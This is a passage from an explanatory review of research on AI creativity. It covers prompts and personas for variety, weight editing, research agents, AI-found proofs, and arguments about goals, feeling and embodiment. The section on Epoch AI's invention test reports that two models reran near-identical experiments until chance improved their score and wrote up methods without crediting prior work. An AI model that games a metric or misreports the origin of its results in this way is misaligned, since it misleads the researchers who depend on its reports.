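A better prompt might bring out more variety if it is still in the weights. Telling a model to be creative helps somewhat. Wenger and Kenett told their models to be bold and original and promised them $200 for the best score. The average distance between models' lists rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised it a little, to 0.492.

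Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. The best one cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas hardly changed, and the researchers could classify fewer of the answers.

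Deng and colleagues based their approach on knowledge partitioning, giving each of the 99 sessions a different persona to answer as. In one version, the personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Strava. In another, they were ordinary people picked at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for libraries and a small business owner in Memphis who distrusts IT services.

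They also tested a way to reduce fixation. The model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then wrote out the full ideas. The table shows the number of combinations out of 810 and the exploration rate for 99 sessions of each kind.

| Method | GPT-4o combinations | GPT-4o exploration rate | GPT-5.6 Sol combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol exploration rate |
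|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 1.02 | 68 | 0.99 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 0.99 | 172 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 | 198 | 0.82 |
| List titles, then revise | 162 | 1.35 | 144 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary personas, list and revise | 264 | 1.07 | 263 | 1.22 |
| *People, plain request* | *208* | *1.02* | *208* | *1.02* |

With GPT-4o, ordinary personas did as well as people and better than entrepreneur personas. Deng and colleagues think the entrepreneur personas did worse because articles tend to mention famous founders together, so the model associates them with similar ideas. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between the two kinds of persona was smaller and could have been due to chance.

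The personas made each session narrower, though. Someone who asks GPT-4o to think like a birdwatcher gets an unusual first idea and then more ideas about birds. Listing and revising instead made each session range more widely. The two methods worked best in combination, and together they produced a wider range of ideas than people did.

Listing and revising did not help people. Deng and colleagues had another 83 people write ten short titles and then revise them. This group covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for the same number of people using the ordinary method, and its exploration rate barely changed. The researchers compare this to how people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one, whereas a model can follow the instruction.

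That may be right, but the models were told to make their ideas different from one another, while people were told to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version. Someone could do that ten times without making the list any more varied. People also had to do the extra work by hand, and their enthusiasm probably faded as they went. A fairer test would give people the models' instruction and pay them for variety.

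The study also didn't measure how good the ideas were. A session that answers as a software engineer who has never used a certain search program will probably suggest unusual fitness products, but people may not want to buy them.

Another approach is verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026. The user asks a model for several answers and an estimated probability for each, and then the user or a program picks from the list. A rare answer is more likely to appear in a list of five than as the model's only reply. But a hundred sessions could still produce much the same five answers, so the method doesn't obviously solve the problem of a shared starting point.

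### Changing the weights

Researchers can also change the model itself. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter more when a model reads a creative request than when it reads an ordinary one. Their shortest pair of requests was "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it, selected those that ranked highly only for the creative requests, and made them slightly larger. The method needs no further training or examples of creative work.

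They tried this on six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The altered models scored on average at the 94th percentile of people on the Divergent Association Task, compared with the 88th for the same models when prompted to be creative. That advantage is probably a little inflated, because the researchers used this same test to choose the best settings for each model.

The other tests are more convincing, because the researchers carried over the settings without adjusting them. In all, 720 people rated uses for everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges without knowing which came from an altered model. On average, raters found the altered models' uses more original by about a third of a standard deviation and more surprising by slightly more. They also found the altered models' game-show challenges more original. Changing the activations instead of the weights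 worked just as well on the Divergent Association Task but did not reliably improve the uses or the challenges.

Changing the weights also made the models repeat themselves less on all three tasks, but it made the uses they suggested less useful. One altered model suggested hollowing out a book and gluing in wooden strips to make a giant marimba, which the raters found very original but not very practical. Schapiro and colleagues also found signs that the weights behind varied answers overlap with those behind factual reasoning, so a model that gives more unusual answers may also get more facts wrong.

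## Can models produce ideas their training text did not contain?

Making a marimba out of a hollow book is an unusual idea, but models' training text already mentions books, glue and marimbas. Critics often say that a language model, because it learned to predict existing text, can only repeat that text or rearrange pieces of it. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, treats the question as open in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), which asks whether models can infer new rules about the world or can only find "simple derivations of what they have already seen".

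### Copying, recombining and changing the rules

The objection covers several different claims. A model copies if it gives an idea somebody already had, perhaps in new words. It recombines if it joins known ideas in a way nobody has tried. It would do something more radical, which Boden calls transformational creativity, if it changed the rules that decide which ideas are possible. Arnold Schoenberg did this in the early twentieth century when he wrote music with no home key.

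How seriously recombination limits a model depends on the size of the pieces it recombines. Every English novel rearranges familiar words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so most of the longer sentences a model writes are probably new. But a new sentence can express an old idea, so the objection that models only recombine is interesting only if it is about ideas.

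A model can in principle produce a new idea, because the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing. The practical dispute is whether good new ideas are likely enough to appear, and whether anyone would recognise them.

### Copies that look new

Scientific papers are a useful place to look for copying because earlier papers are mostly public. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, describes a test on models from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's were no longer rated as more novel, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas.

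The reviewers may also have missed copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without crediting the source. Plagiarism software failed to flag these documents. An ordinary reviewer, who has not read every paper and assumes that authors are honest, could easily have taken them for original work.

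The other 76 per cent may not all have been original, because the experts may have missed some sources. Nobody can list everything in a model's training text, and experts disagree about how similar two ideas have to be before one counts as a copy.

### A pun in miniature

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by inventing small artificial tasks in which they knew everything the model had seen. One of these tasks imitates puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, even though it comes last, because it connects shoes with spies.

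In the task, each "parent" symbol has links to several "child" symbols. The model learns from triplets of two children followed by their shared parent, much as "shoes" and "spies" come before "sneakers" in the joke. It then has to write valid triplets of its own. Its score is the share of its answers that are valid, different from one another and absent from the training examples. If a model writes 100 triplets and 60 are valid, but 35 of those come from the training examples and another 5 are repeats, the remaining 20 give it a score of 0.2.

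Suppose there are five parents with ten children each. Twenty-five training triplets, each with a parent and two of its children, can show every child once. If the order of the children doesn't matter, there are 225 valid triplets, so 200 are not in the training text. A model that picked a parent and then any two of its children could write all of them.

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't encourage it to choose a parent in advance, because a shortcut works. Both children come before the parent in the training text, so the model only needs to find the parent they share. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Without a parent chosen in advance, the model has to predict the second child from the first. In this example, each child appears with only one sibling in the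 training text, so the model's best prediction is that sibling, and it reproduces a training triplet.

The model could still learn which children go together, but it would need to see most of the 225 pairs, while a model that planned ahead would need only the 50 links between parents and children. In general, the number of examples a model needs without planning ahead grows with the square of the number of children per parent.

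The experiments fit this account. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to predict the next token, it copied a lot. Its score on this task, and on a harder one that involved finding triangles in a network, was nearly five times as high when they instead trained it to predict all the tokens together without seeing the earlier ones.

Random text helped too. The researchers put a meaningless string of characters before each training example, then gave the trained model new strings. It wrote varied triplets even when it always chose the most likely token, whereas without the strings it scored almost zero at ordinary temperatures. Nagarajan and colleagues don't fully understand why. They suggest that the string lets the model settle on one plan at the start instead of keeping many open as it writes. Personas may do something similar for product ideas,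 since they also give each session a different starting point.

These results suggest that the models learn the task inefficiently, not that they can't learn it, because the gap should shrink with more training examples. The task also needs no planning if the parent token comes first, and a reasoning model can write "sneakers" in its working before it writes the joke. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this would always work, because listing candidates one by one is impractical when there are too many. But they didn't test reasoning models, and they left out transformational creativity.

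### Planning a rhyme

A much larger model does plan ahead in at least one kind of writing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. In one case, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model's activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the second line. It then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

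When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activations for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. The planned word therefore affected the whole line, including words well before it.

This is good evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can plan beyond it. Training may encourage such planning, since a model that represents the coming rhyme can better predict the words before it. However, "rabbit" is a fairly obvious rhyme for "grab it", so the experiment doesn't show that the model can use a plan to reach a new idea.

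### Asking agents to invent something

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The group chose SDPO, a recently discovered training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen SDPO, to find something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access, and had to come up with a technique, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results.

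GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance at all. Sol's figure would have been 35 per cent if the researchers had ignored how much its technique slowed training. Its small gain apparently came from earlier methods it had already learned. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned the earlier work behind their methods. Like the documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study, the write-ups could have misled a reader who didn't check them.

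The test is hard to interpret as a measure of ideas alone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably read the SDPO paper in training, also failed to match its result, so carrying out the idea was an obstacle too. Epoch AI also chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many human researchers have presumably spent as much computing time on techniques that didn't work, and nobody gave a group of them the same task.

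Other tests of AI research have had similar but slightly more mixed results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran autonomous research projects with models that included Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the best results all used ingredients similar to published ones. But *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about training an image classifier as quickly as possible, reports that Fable added something new to a leading solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an existing solution.

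The largest experiment gave agents much more freedom. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets, and the agents wrote the code, ran the experiments, reviewed one another's work and produced 936 papers. In most of the experiments, the agents trained or examined small language models.

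The researchers compared 125 of the agents' papers with 166 written by people on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

In most of their papers, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

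The gap is partly due to how the papers were selected. The human papers had all been through review at major conferences, which favour new methods, while the agents' papers had not. The agents also began to get as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which is good for science but gives them less reason to invent a winning method. In a fairer comparison with 202 unselected human preprints, the agents' papers scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour. But the judges in that comparison were language models that read only the text, and the study found that such judges failed a simple check with scrambled words. The true gap in new concepts probably lies between these two results.

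In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader rather than exploring more widely. This suggests that putting more agents on a problem won't necessarily produce a wider range of ideas.

### New theorems

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models do more than copy, since a proof that nobody has found can't be in the training text. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results are full solutions and 42 per cent come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

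On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean and then checking the result with a second, independently written program, which found no errors.

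In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI solved them or heavily helped the people who did.

Most of the AI results are general proofs rather than counterexamples. One shape that breaks a claim about all shapes is enough to disprove it, so finding a counterexample can sound more like trying many possibilities than having an idea. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21 per cent.

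Many of these proofs seem to work by recombination. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer called both solutions deeply creative. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

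So these models did find things that were not in their training text, often by combining things that were. In Sauer's example, the model also applied a method from one setting to another that looked very different, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. As far as the published accounts show, nobody told the model that Sauer's trick might help, although OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results.

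### Why a proof is easier to find than a story

The contrast between these theorems and the agents' thin record on new concepts may have a lot to do with how easily each can be checked. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a good new idea each time it tries. Its chance of producing at least one is 63 per cent in 1,000 independent attempts and more than 99 per cent in 5,000. If the idea is a proof in Lean, a program can pick it out. If it is the plot of a novel, somebody has to read all 5,000 plots, which takes 83 hours at a minute each, and may not notice the good one.

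AI research falls somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether a technique improves a score, but each attempt uses expensive computing time, and scores vary by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 took advantage of that variation in Epoch AI's test. An incorrect proof can't pass by chance, however many times a model submits it.

Checking can't be the whole explanation. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each step, there are 10^20 possible paths, and a program that tried a billion every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. A model has to propose good steps most of the time to find a proof. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of ordinary computing time, far too little for a huge team of agents to have tried everything. OpenAI's search was wide mainly in the number of problems. With about 4,000 to choose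 from, a model could fail on more than nine in ten and still produce hundreds of theorems.

A checker can also improve the model itself. When developers reward answers that a program can verify, the model writes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model may therefore learn methods that no person wrote down. Predicting text is only part of how such a model learned, so the objection's premise is no longer quite true. Good stories and product ideas have no equally reliable reward, since the only signal comes from the opinions of people or of other models.

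Famous problems also come with a clear target. Mathematicians had already decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving and what a proof would have to establish. Someone designing a product or starting a novel has to find a promising question first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, so an advantage at solving problems that people have already defined may not carry over to work that starts with finding a question.

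### Is human invention any different?

If "only recombines" counts against models, it also counts against most human invention, because people recombine too. Sauer introduces the ergodic theory trick with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Even changing the rules can involve recombination. Kekulé's benzene ring broke a rule of chemistry, but rings were not new. Schoenberg gave up the home key but kept using the same twelve notes.

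People can find new material by observing the world, which a model working from text alone cannot do. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he noticed a screen glowing near a covered electrical tube. He could not have predicted the glow by recombining the physics papers of the time. Agents can now run their own experiments, as those in the 35 laboratories did, so this limit isn't permanent. But Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that the text models learn from leaves out much of the practical know-how and many of the failures that scientists depend on.

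Some ideas are missing from models' output even though they are common in the training text. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, for example that a drug makes no difference, as people more freely do. The training text certainly contains plenty of null hypotheses, so the omission must be a matter of habit, like models' use of a few favourite metaphors in place of others.

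It is harder to say whether a model has ever changed the rules of a field. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 of OpenAI's October papers with "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to do new things with them once they understand them. Understanding will take time, especially for the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's draft guide to it runs to 265 pages and depends on thirteen steps it does not prove. Torres (2026), in *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked*, describes three mathematicians' project to turn the code into a readable proof and study any new mathematics in it.

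Kekulé's ring counts as a transformation because of what chemists went on to do with it. Mathematicians can't judge whether the Riemann proof is one until they know which of its ideas are new and have tried them on other problems. They may also find it hard to tell whose ideas they were, since Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the proof.

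## Does creativity need goals, judgement, feeling and a body?

When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, it was presumably Alpöge who wanted a proof. Critics of AI creativity often point to things that people bring to such work and language models may lack: goals of their own, the judgement to tell good ideas from bad ones, feelings, and a body that acts in the world. Any of these might change which ideas a person has. It might also matter by definition, if people only call something creative when it came from a being with goals or feelings. Experiments can show only whether it changes the ideas.

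### Two poems about ashes

Keith Holyoak, the psychologist who tested students with the fortress story, also writes poetry. In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), he compared one of his poems with one that GPT-5 wrote from the same starting point. He thinks human creativity depends on autonomy, which means wanting to create, choosing one's own goals and methods, and judging the result. He counts Mark Runco, another psychologist, among those who think human creativity depends partly on processes that AI systems don't yet have. Runco called one of his papers *AI can only produce artificial creativity* (2023), and in another he proposed updating the standard definition of creativity to account for AI.

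In May 2025 Holyoak watched the last episode of *The Leopard*, a television series in which a dying Sicilian prince searches "the ashes of my mistakes for a few golden specks of happiness". Holyoak was 75, and his house had burned down earlier that year. He had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins for valuables. Within minutes he decided to write a poem called "The Sifter", about someone searching a fading memory.

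He then got stuck for three months. He wanted to include real memories, such as his newborn son looking him in the eye, but scattered memories didn't suit the strict rhyme and metre he prefers. On a trip to Sweden he saw sea grass swaying underwater. The image kept coming back to him and reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had once translated. That gave him the idea of alternating formal stanzas with short, bare ones, and he finished the poem in a few days.

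GPT-5 received the prince's words and a request for an 18-line poem. It began writing after about 15 seconds and finished a few seconds later. Its poem was in rhyming couplets with four beats to the line. Holyoak gave both poems, without saying which was which, to two poets, one a senior editor and critic and the other a young prize-winner. Both identified GPT-5's poem. The younger poet found it "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the senior one compared it to "a closed system of platitudes".

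This is one poem by one poet, who chose the poem, described how he wrote it and had already decided that his was better. The two judges knew that one poem came from an AI, so guessing which one could have influenced their opinions. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of autonomy and effort, because Holyoak revised his poem over three and a half months, while GPT-5 produced a single draft from a short prompt that mentioned neither the fire nor the sea grass. A fairer test would let the model write and compare many drafts, and give it the same notes about Holyoak's life. Holyoak accepts that a person could get a better poem by guiding a model, and that a model with suitable training might have written his.

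The study is more useful as a record of what goals and feelings did. Holyoak wanted to write the poem, so he went back to it when it wasn't working. The fire made one line from television stand out, and the sea grass gave him a new cue, much as Smith's account of incubation would predict. Other parts of the poem needed no such experience. He found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, which led him to the image of last year's first snowflake, although it never snows where he lives.

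### Can someone else supply the goal?

One reply to the argument from autonomy is that a goal can come from somebody else. Pope Julius II commissioned Michelangelo to paint the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and people don't think less of the painting because of that. A person with a commission still has to set smaller goals along the way, but models do this too. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it wrote the line.

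Someone working on commission skips the first step of noticing that something is worth doing. Holyoak found his subject while watching television for pleasure, whereas a chatbot produces nothing until someone sends it a message. Developers can leave an agent running with a general instruction to look for interesting problems, but it would then need to choose well, and research agents so far explore a narrower range of questions than people do. This narrow range is better evidence that goals matter than the fact that a user typed the prompt, because it is a weakness in the ideas themselves. But it may come from the training that makes models' answers alike and have little to do with whether they have goals.

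### Shoes and footprints

People have argued about whether creativity needs feeling since the early days of computers. In 1949 the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Alan Turing quoted the passage the following year and rejected its argument.

Holyoak sides with Jefferson and explains why with an analogy. Anything that protects a foot is a shoe, whatever its origin, but a footprint has to come from a foot, so a perfect copy made with a tool is a fake. If art is partly an expression of someone's experience, it resembles the footprint, and a poem by a machine that feels nothing is a fake however good it sounds. Holyoak thinks most products outside the arts are more like shoes. For example, people would welcome a cure for cancer whether or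 not its inventor had feelings.

This argument is about what art is, so neither better poems from a model nor readers' reactions could refute it. Readers' reactions do show, though, that many people can't tell a model's poems from a person's. Holyoak cites evidence that non-expert readers prefer AI poems for their simplicity, and often conclude from this preference that a person wrote them.

Pearson and colleagues' account seems to allow a process to count as creative without feeling. People who hold this view can accept everything Holyoak says about his own poem. They see feeling as one way to do certain jobs, such as marking which memories matter, keeping someone at a task and helping them notice that a line is false. They think another system might do those jobs differently. Holyoak suggests that scientists' experiences may also give them insights that machines can't easily reach, but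 nobody has yet shown that a particular kind of idea is out of reach for a system without feelings.

### Generating and evaluating

Psychologists often describe creative work as a cycle in which people produce candidate ideas, judge them, and use those judgements to produce better ones. Holyoak, for example, thought of "drifter" as a rhyme for "sifter", rejected it as too obvious, and eventually used "laughter". Brain researchers usually link producing ideas to the default mode network, a set of regions active when people daydream or remember, and judging them to the frontoparietal network, which is active when people control their attention. The division is rough, since both networks can be active when people judge their own ideas.

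A language model does some of its judging during training. Post-training rewards the kinds of answer that people or checking programs approve of, so the model can write an acceptable answer without first rejecting others. A reasoning model can also judge as it works, by writing out several candidates and comparing them. Either way, the result depends on whether the model can recognise a good idea.

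Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, compared how 64 Chinese participants and 64 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o judge creativity. Each participant and run rated 24 ideas, such as using a pencil as a clock hand, for novelty, appropriateness and overall creativity. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how much weight each gave to novelty and to appropriateness when judging creativity. People who gave more weight to novelty tended to give less to appropriateness (a correlation of −0.39), while GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people trade novelty off against appropriateness and that the two newer models don't.

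That conclusion is doubtful. The correlation among people shows that some care more about novelty and others more about practicality. Sixty-four runs of one model come from the same weights, so they differ mostly by chance and might show no correlation even if the model traded the two off every time. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, also had a stronger trade-off (−0.67) than people did, which is odd if a trade-off is a mark of real creative thinking.

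In another experiment, people and models picked the most creative of 12 ideas. People chose better than GPT-4o, but not reliably better than GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. All three models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### What goes into a rating

Two judges can agree on a score for different reasons. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to practical problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments remember information. Each person scored each solution for originality, explained the score, and then rated the solution's cleverness, remoteness (distance from everyday ideas) and uncommonness, which are supposed to contribute to originality. About half first saw three example solutions with scores. Two small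 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same task.

The researchers compared these originality scores with reference scores from panels of at least three trained engineers. The models' scores matched the panels' more closely than those of the 72 individuals did. Without examples, the correlations with the reference scores were 0.44 for individuals and 0.60 and 0.67 for the models. With examples, they were 0.47 for individuals and 0.74 and 0.76 for the models.

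But the models barely distinguished the three qualities. In people's ratings, the correlations among originality and the three qualities ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so a solution could be clever without being unusual. In the models' ratings, the correlations with originality rose as high as 0.99 once the models had seen the examples, so a model that gave a solution 4 for originality would give it 4 for nearly everything else. The models also rated most solutions 2 out of 5 and hardly ever gave a 5.

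The format may explain part of this. A model wrote all four scores in one short answer, so the first number was in its context and easy to repeat. The models' closer match to the panels is also less impressive than it sounds, because a reference score averages several people's ratings, while one person's rating varies a lot by chance. The average of a few people would probably have matched the panels better than any one of them. Still, a small model's separate marks for cleverness and rarity are unlikely to help a user understand why an idea scored badly.

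### Choosing between research plans

Judgement is hardest to measure when nobody can check the answer. For the *TASTE* benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart.

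Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance and most models were not clearly better. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

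Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents. So skill at other work doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it. This may come from post-training, which rewards answers that do what the user asked, whereas a good research plan sometimes improves on the question. The scores are also uncertain because the labels are the opinions of researchers who agree with one another, so a model that spotted a flaw they had all missed would be marked wrong.

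*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this by comparing models' proposals with the research that scientists went on to publish. Six models read research literature that stopped in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the comparison papers came from the same four areas in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the scientists but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which came from a model, the proposals with no human counterpart did worst, so they did not generally look like overlooked opportunities. The models' proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

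Models do much better when they can see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent did the programming for every model. The experts used 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach their score, so the model could do in about 17 hours of computing what took an expert 40.

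The benchmark has only eight tasks, so the true multiplier could be from about 1.2 to 4.4. Even the low end would put Opus 5.5 ahead of the best expert attempt at each problem. This lead is compatible with the poor results on TASTE, because a judge there has to predict which plan would work without trying either, while a model in TasteVal loses only some computing time on a poor first guess and can use the next result to correct it.

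Of the four things that models may lack, judgement has the best evidence that it changes which ideas appear. But that evidence concerns research plans and comes from comparing models with people who have spent years watching plans succeed and fail. Most people lack that experience, and nobody has tested them on the same 92 pairs.

### The giant gourd

In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), a man named Huizi receives an enormous gourd. He tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, but the ladle is too big to dip into anything, so he smashes it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't float in it on the rivers and lakes.

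Zappulli, in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, uses the story to argue that creativity starts in perception. Huizi went through the uses for gourds that he had learned from his culture, while Zhuangzi saw the gourd differently. In the *Zhuangzi*, the world has its own structure but can be divided up in more than one way, much as two people can see different things in the same inkblot. Zappulli contrasts this with Boden's account, in which people combine ideas they already have. He thinks language models do this kind of combining, but that seeing things anew requires a living body that interacts with the world.

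The story is a weak test because the task is to find a new use for an object, as in the Alternative Uses Test, on which models outscore the average person. A model could also have read the *Zhuangzi*. A better test would require the solver to see something in a new way, and Zhang and colleagues tried one with picture puzzles. In one picture, a man with a W on his shirt hits a man with an E on his. The answer is "white", because the action supplies the middle of the word: W-hit-E.

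People picked the right answer from a list much more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo did. When people were right, 72 per cent of their explanations described seeing the parts of the puzzle in a new way, while about 70 per cent of the models' explanations described reasoning from the information given. This fits Zappulli's argument, but in another of the study's experiments the two models beat people at similar puzzles that required coming up with the answer. The list also included an option to reject all the answers, which the models may have been prone to choose. Both models are old, so they may also have done worse because they had trouble reading the pictures.

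Blind people lack one kind of bodily experience, yet Mamus and colleagues found that they know much the same things about everyday objects as sighted people do. Language and the other senses can apparently make up for much of the missing visual experience. This weakens the idea that people must see to know what things are like, and so to have ideas about them. It doesn't show that a body is unnecessary, because blind people still handle objects, get tired and need to carry water, and nobody can test a person who has learned everything from text.

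The argument that creativity needs a body is strongest where people's ideas depend on something writers seldom mention. The green pickle cars may be an example. But models also produced them when the prompt was changed, so having a body would have affected only which ideas came to mind first, not which were possible.

### Comparing models with brains

If feeling, judgement or a body made human creative thinking wholly unlike a model's processing, we might expect a model's activations to look nothing like brain activity. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using brain scans of 170 people who thought of original uses for objects and, as a control task, named objects' typical properties. Shown a kite, one person suggested writing on it in the first task and said "rectangular" in the second.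 The researchers gave the same instructions to 24 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers compared patterns of differences because a point in the brain can't be matched directly with a number in a model. For every pair of objects, they measured the difference in brain activity and the difference in the model's activations, then checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order by both measures. In the invented numbers below, the two rankings match perfectly.

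| Pair of objects | Difference in the brain | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| brick and candle | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| candle and comb | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| brick and comb | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each person saw roughly 23 objects in a task, and 23 objects make 253 such pairs. Scans are noisy, so the researchers divided each score by the best match the data allowed.

Larger models matched the default mode network more closely (correlation 0.55). Models that matched it more closely also tended to produce more original ideas (correlation 0.52), but this second result is less robust. The correlation fell to 0.40 without the smallest model, and when the researchers used only the models' rank order it fell to 0.26, too low to distinguish from chance.

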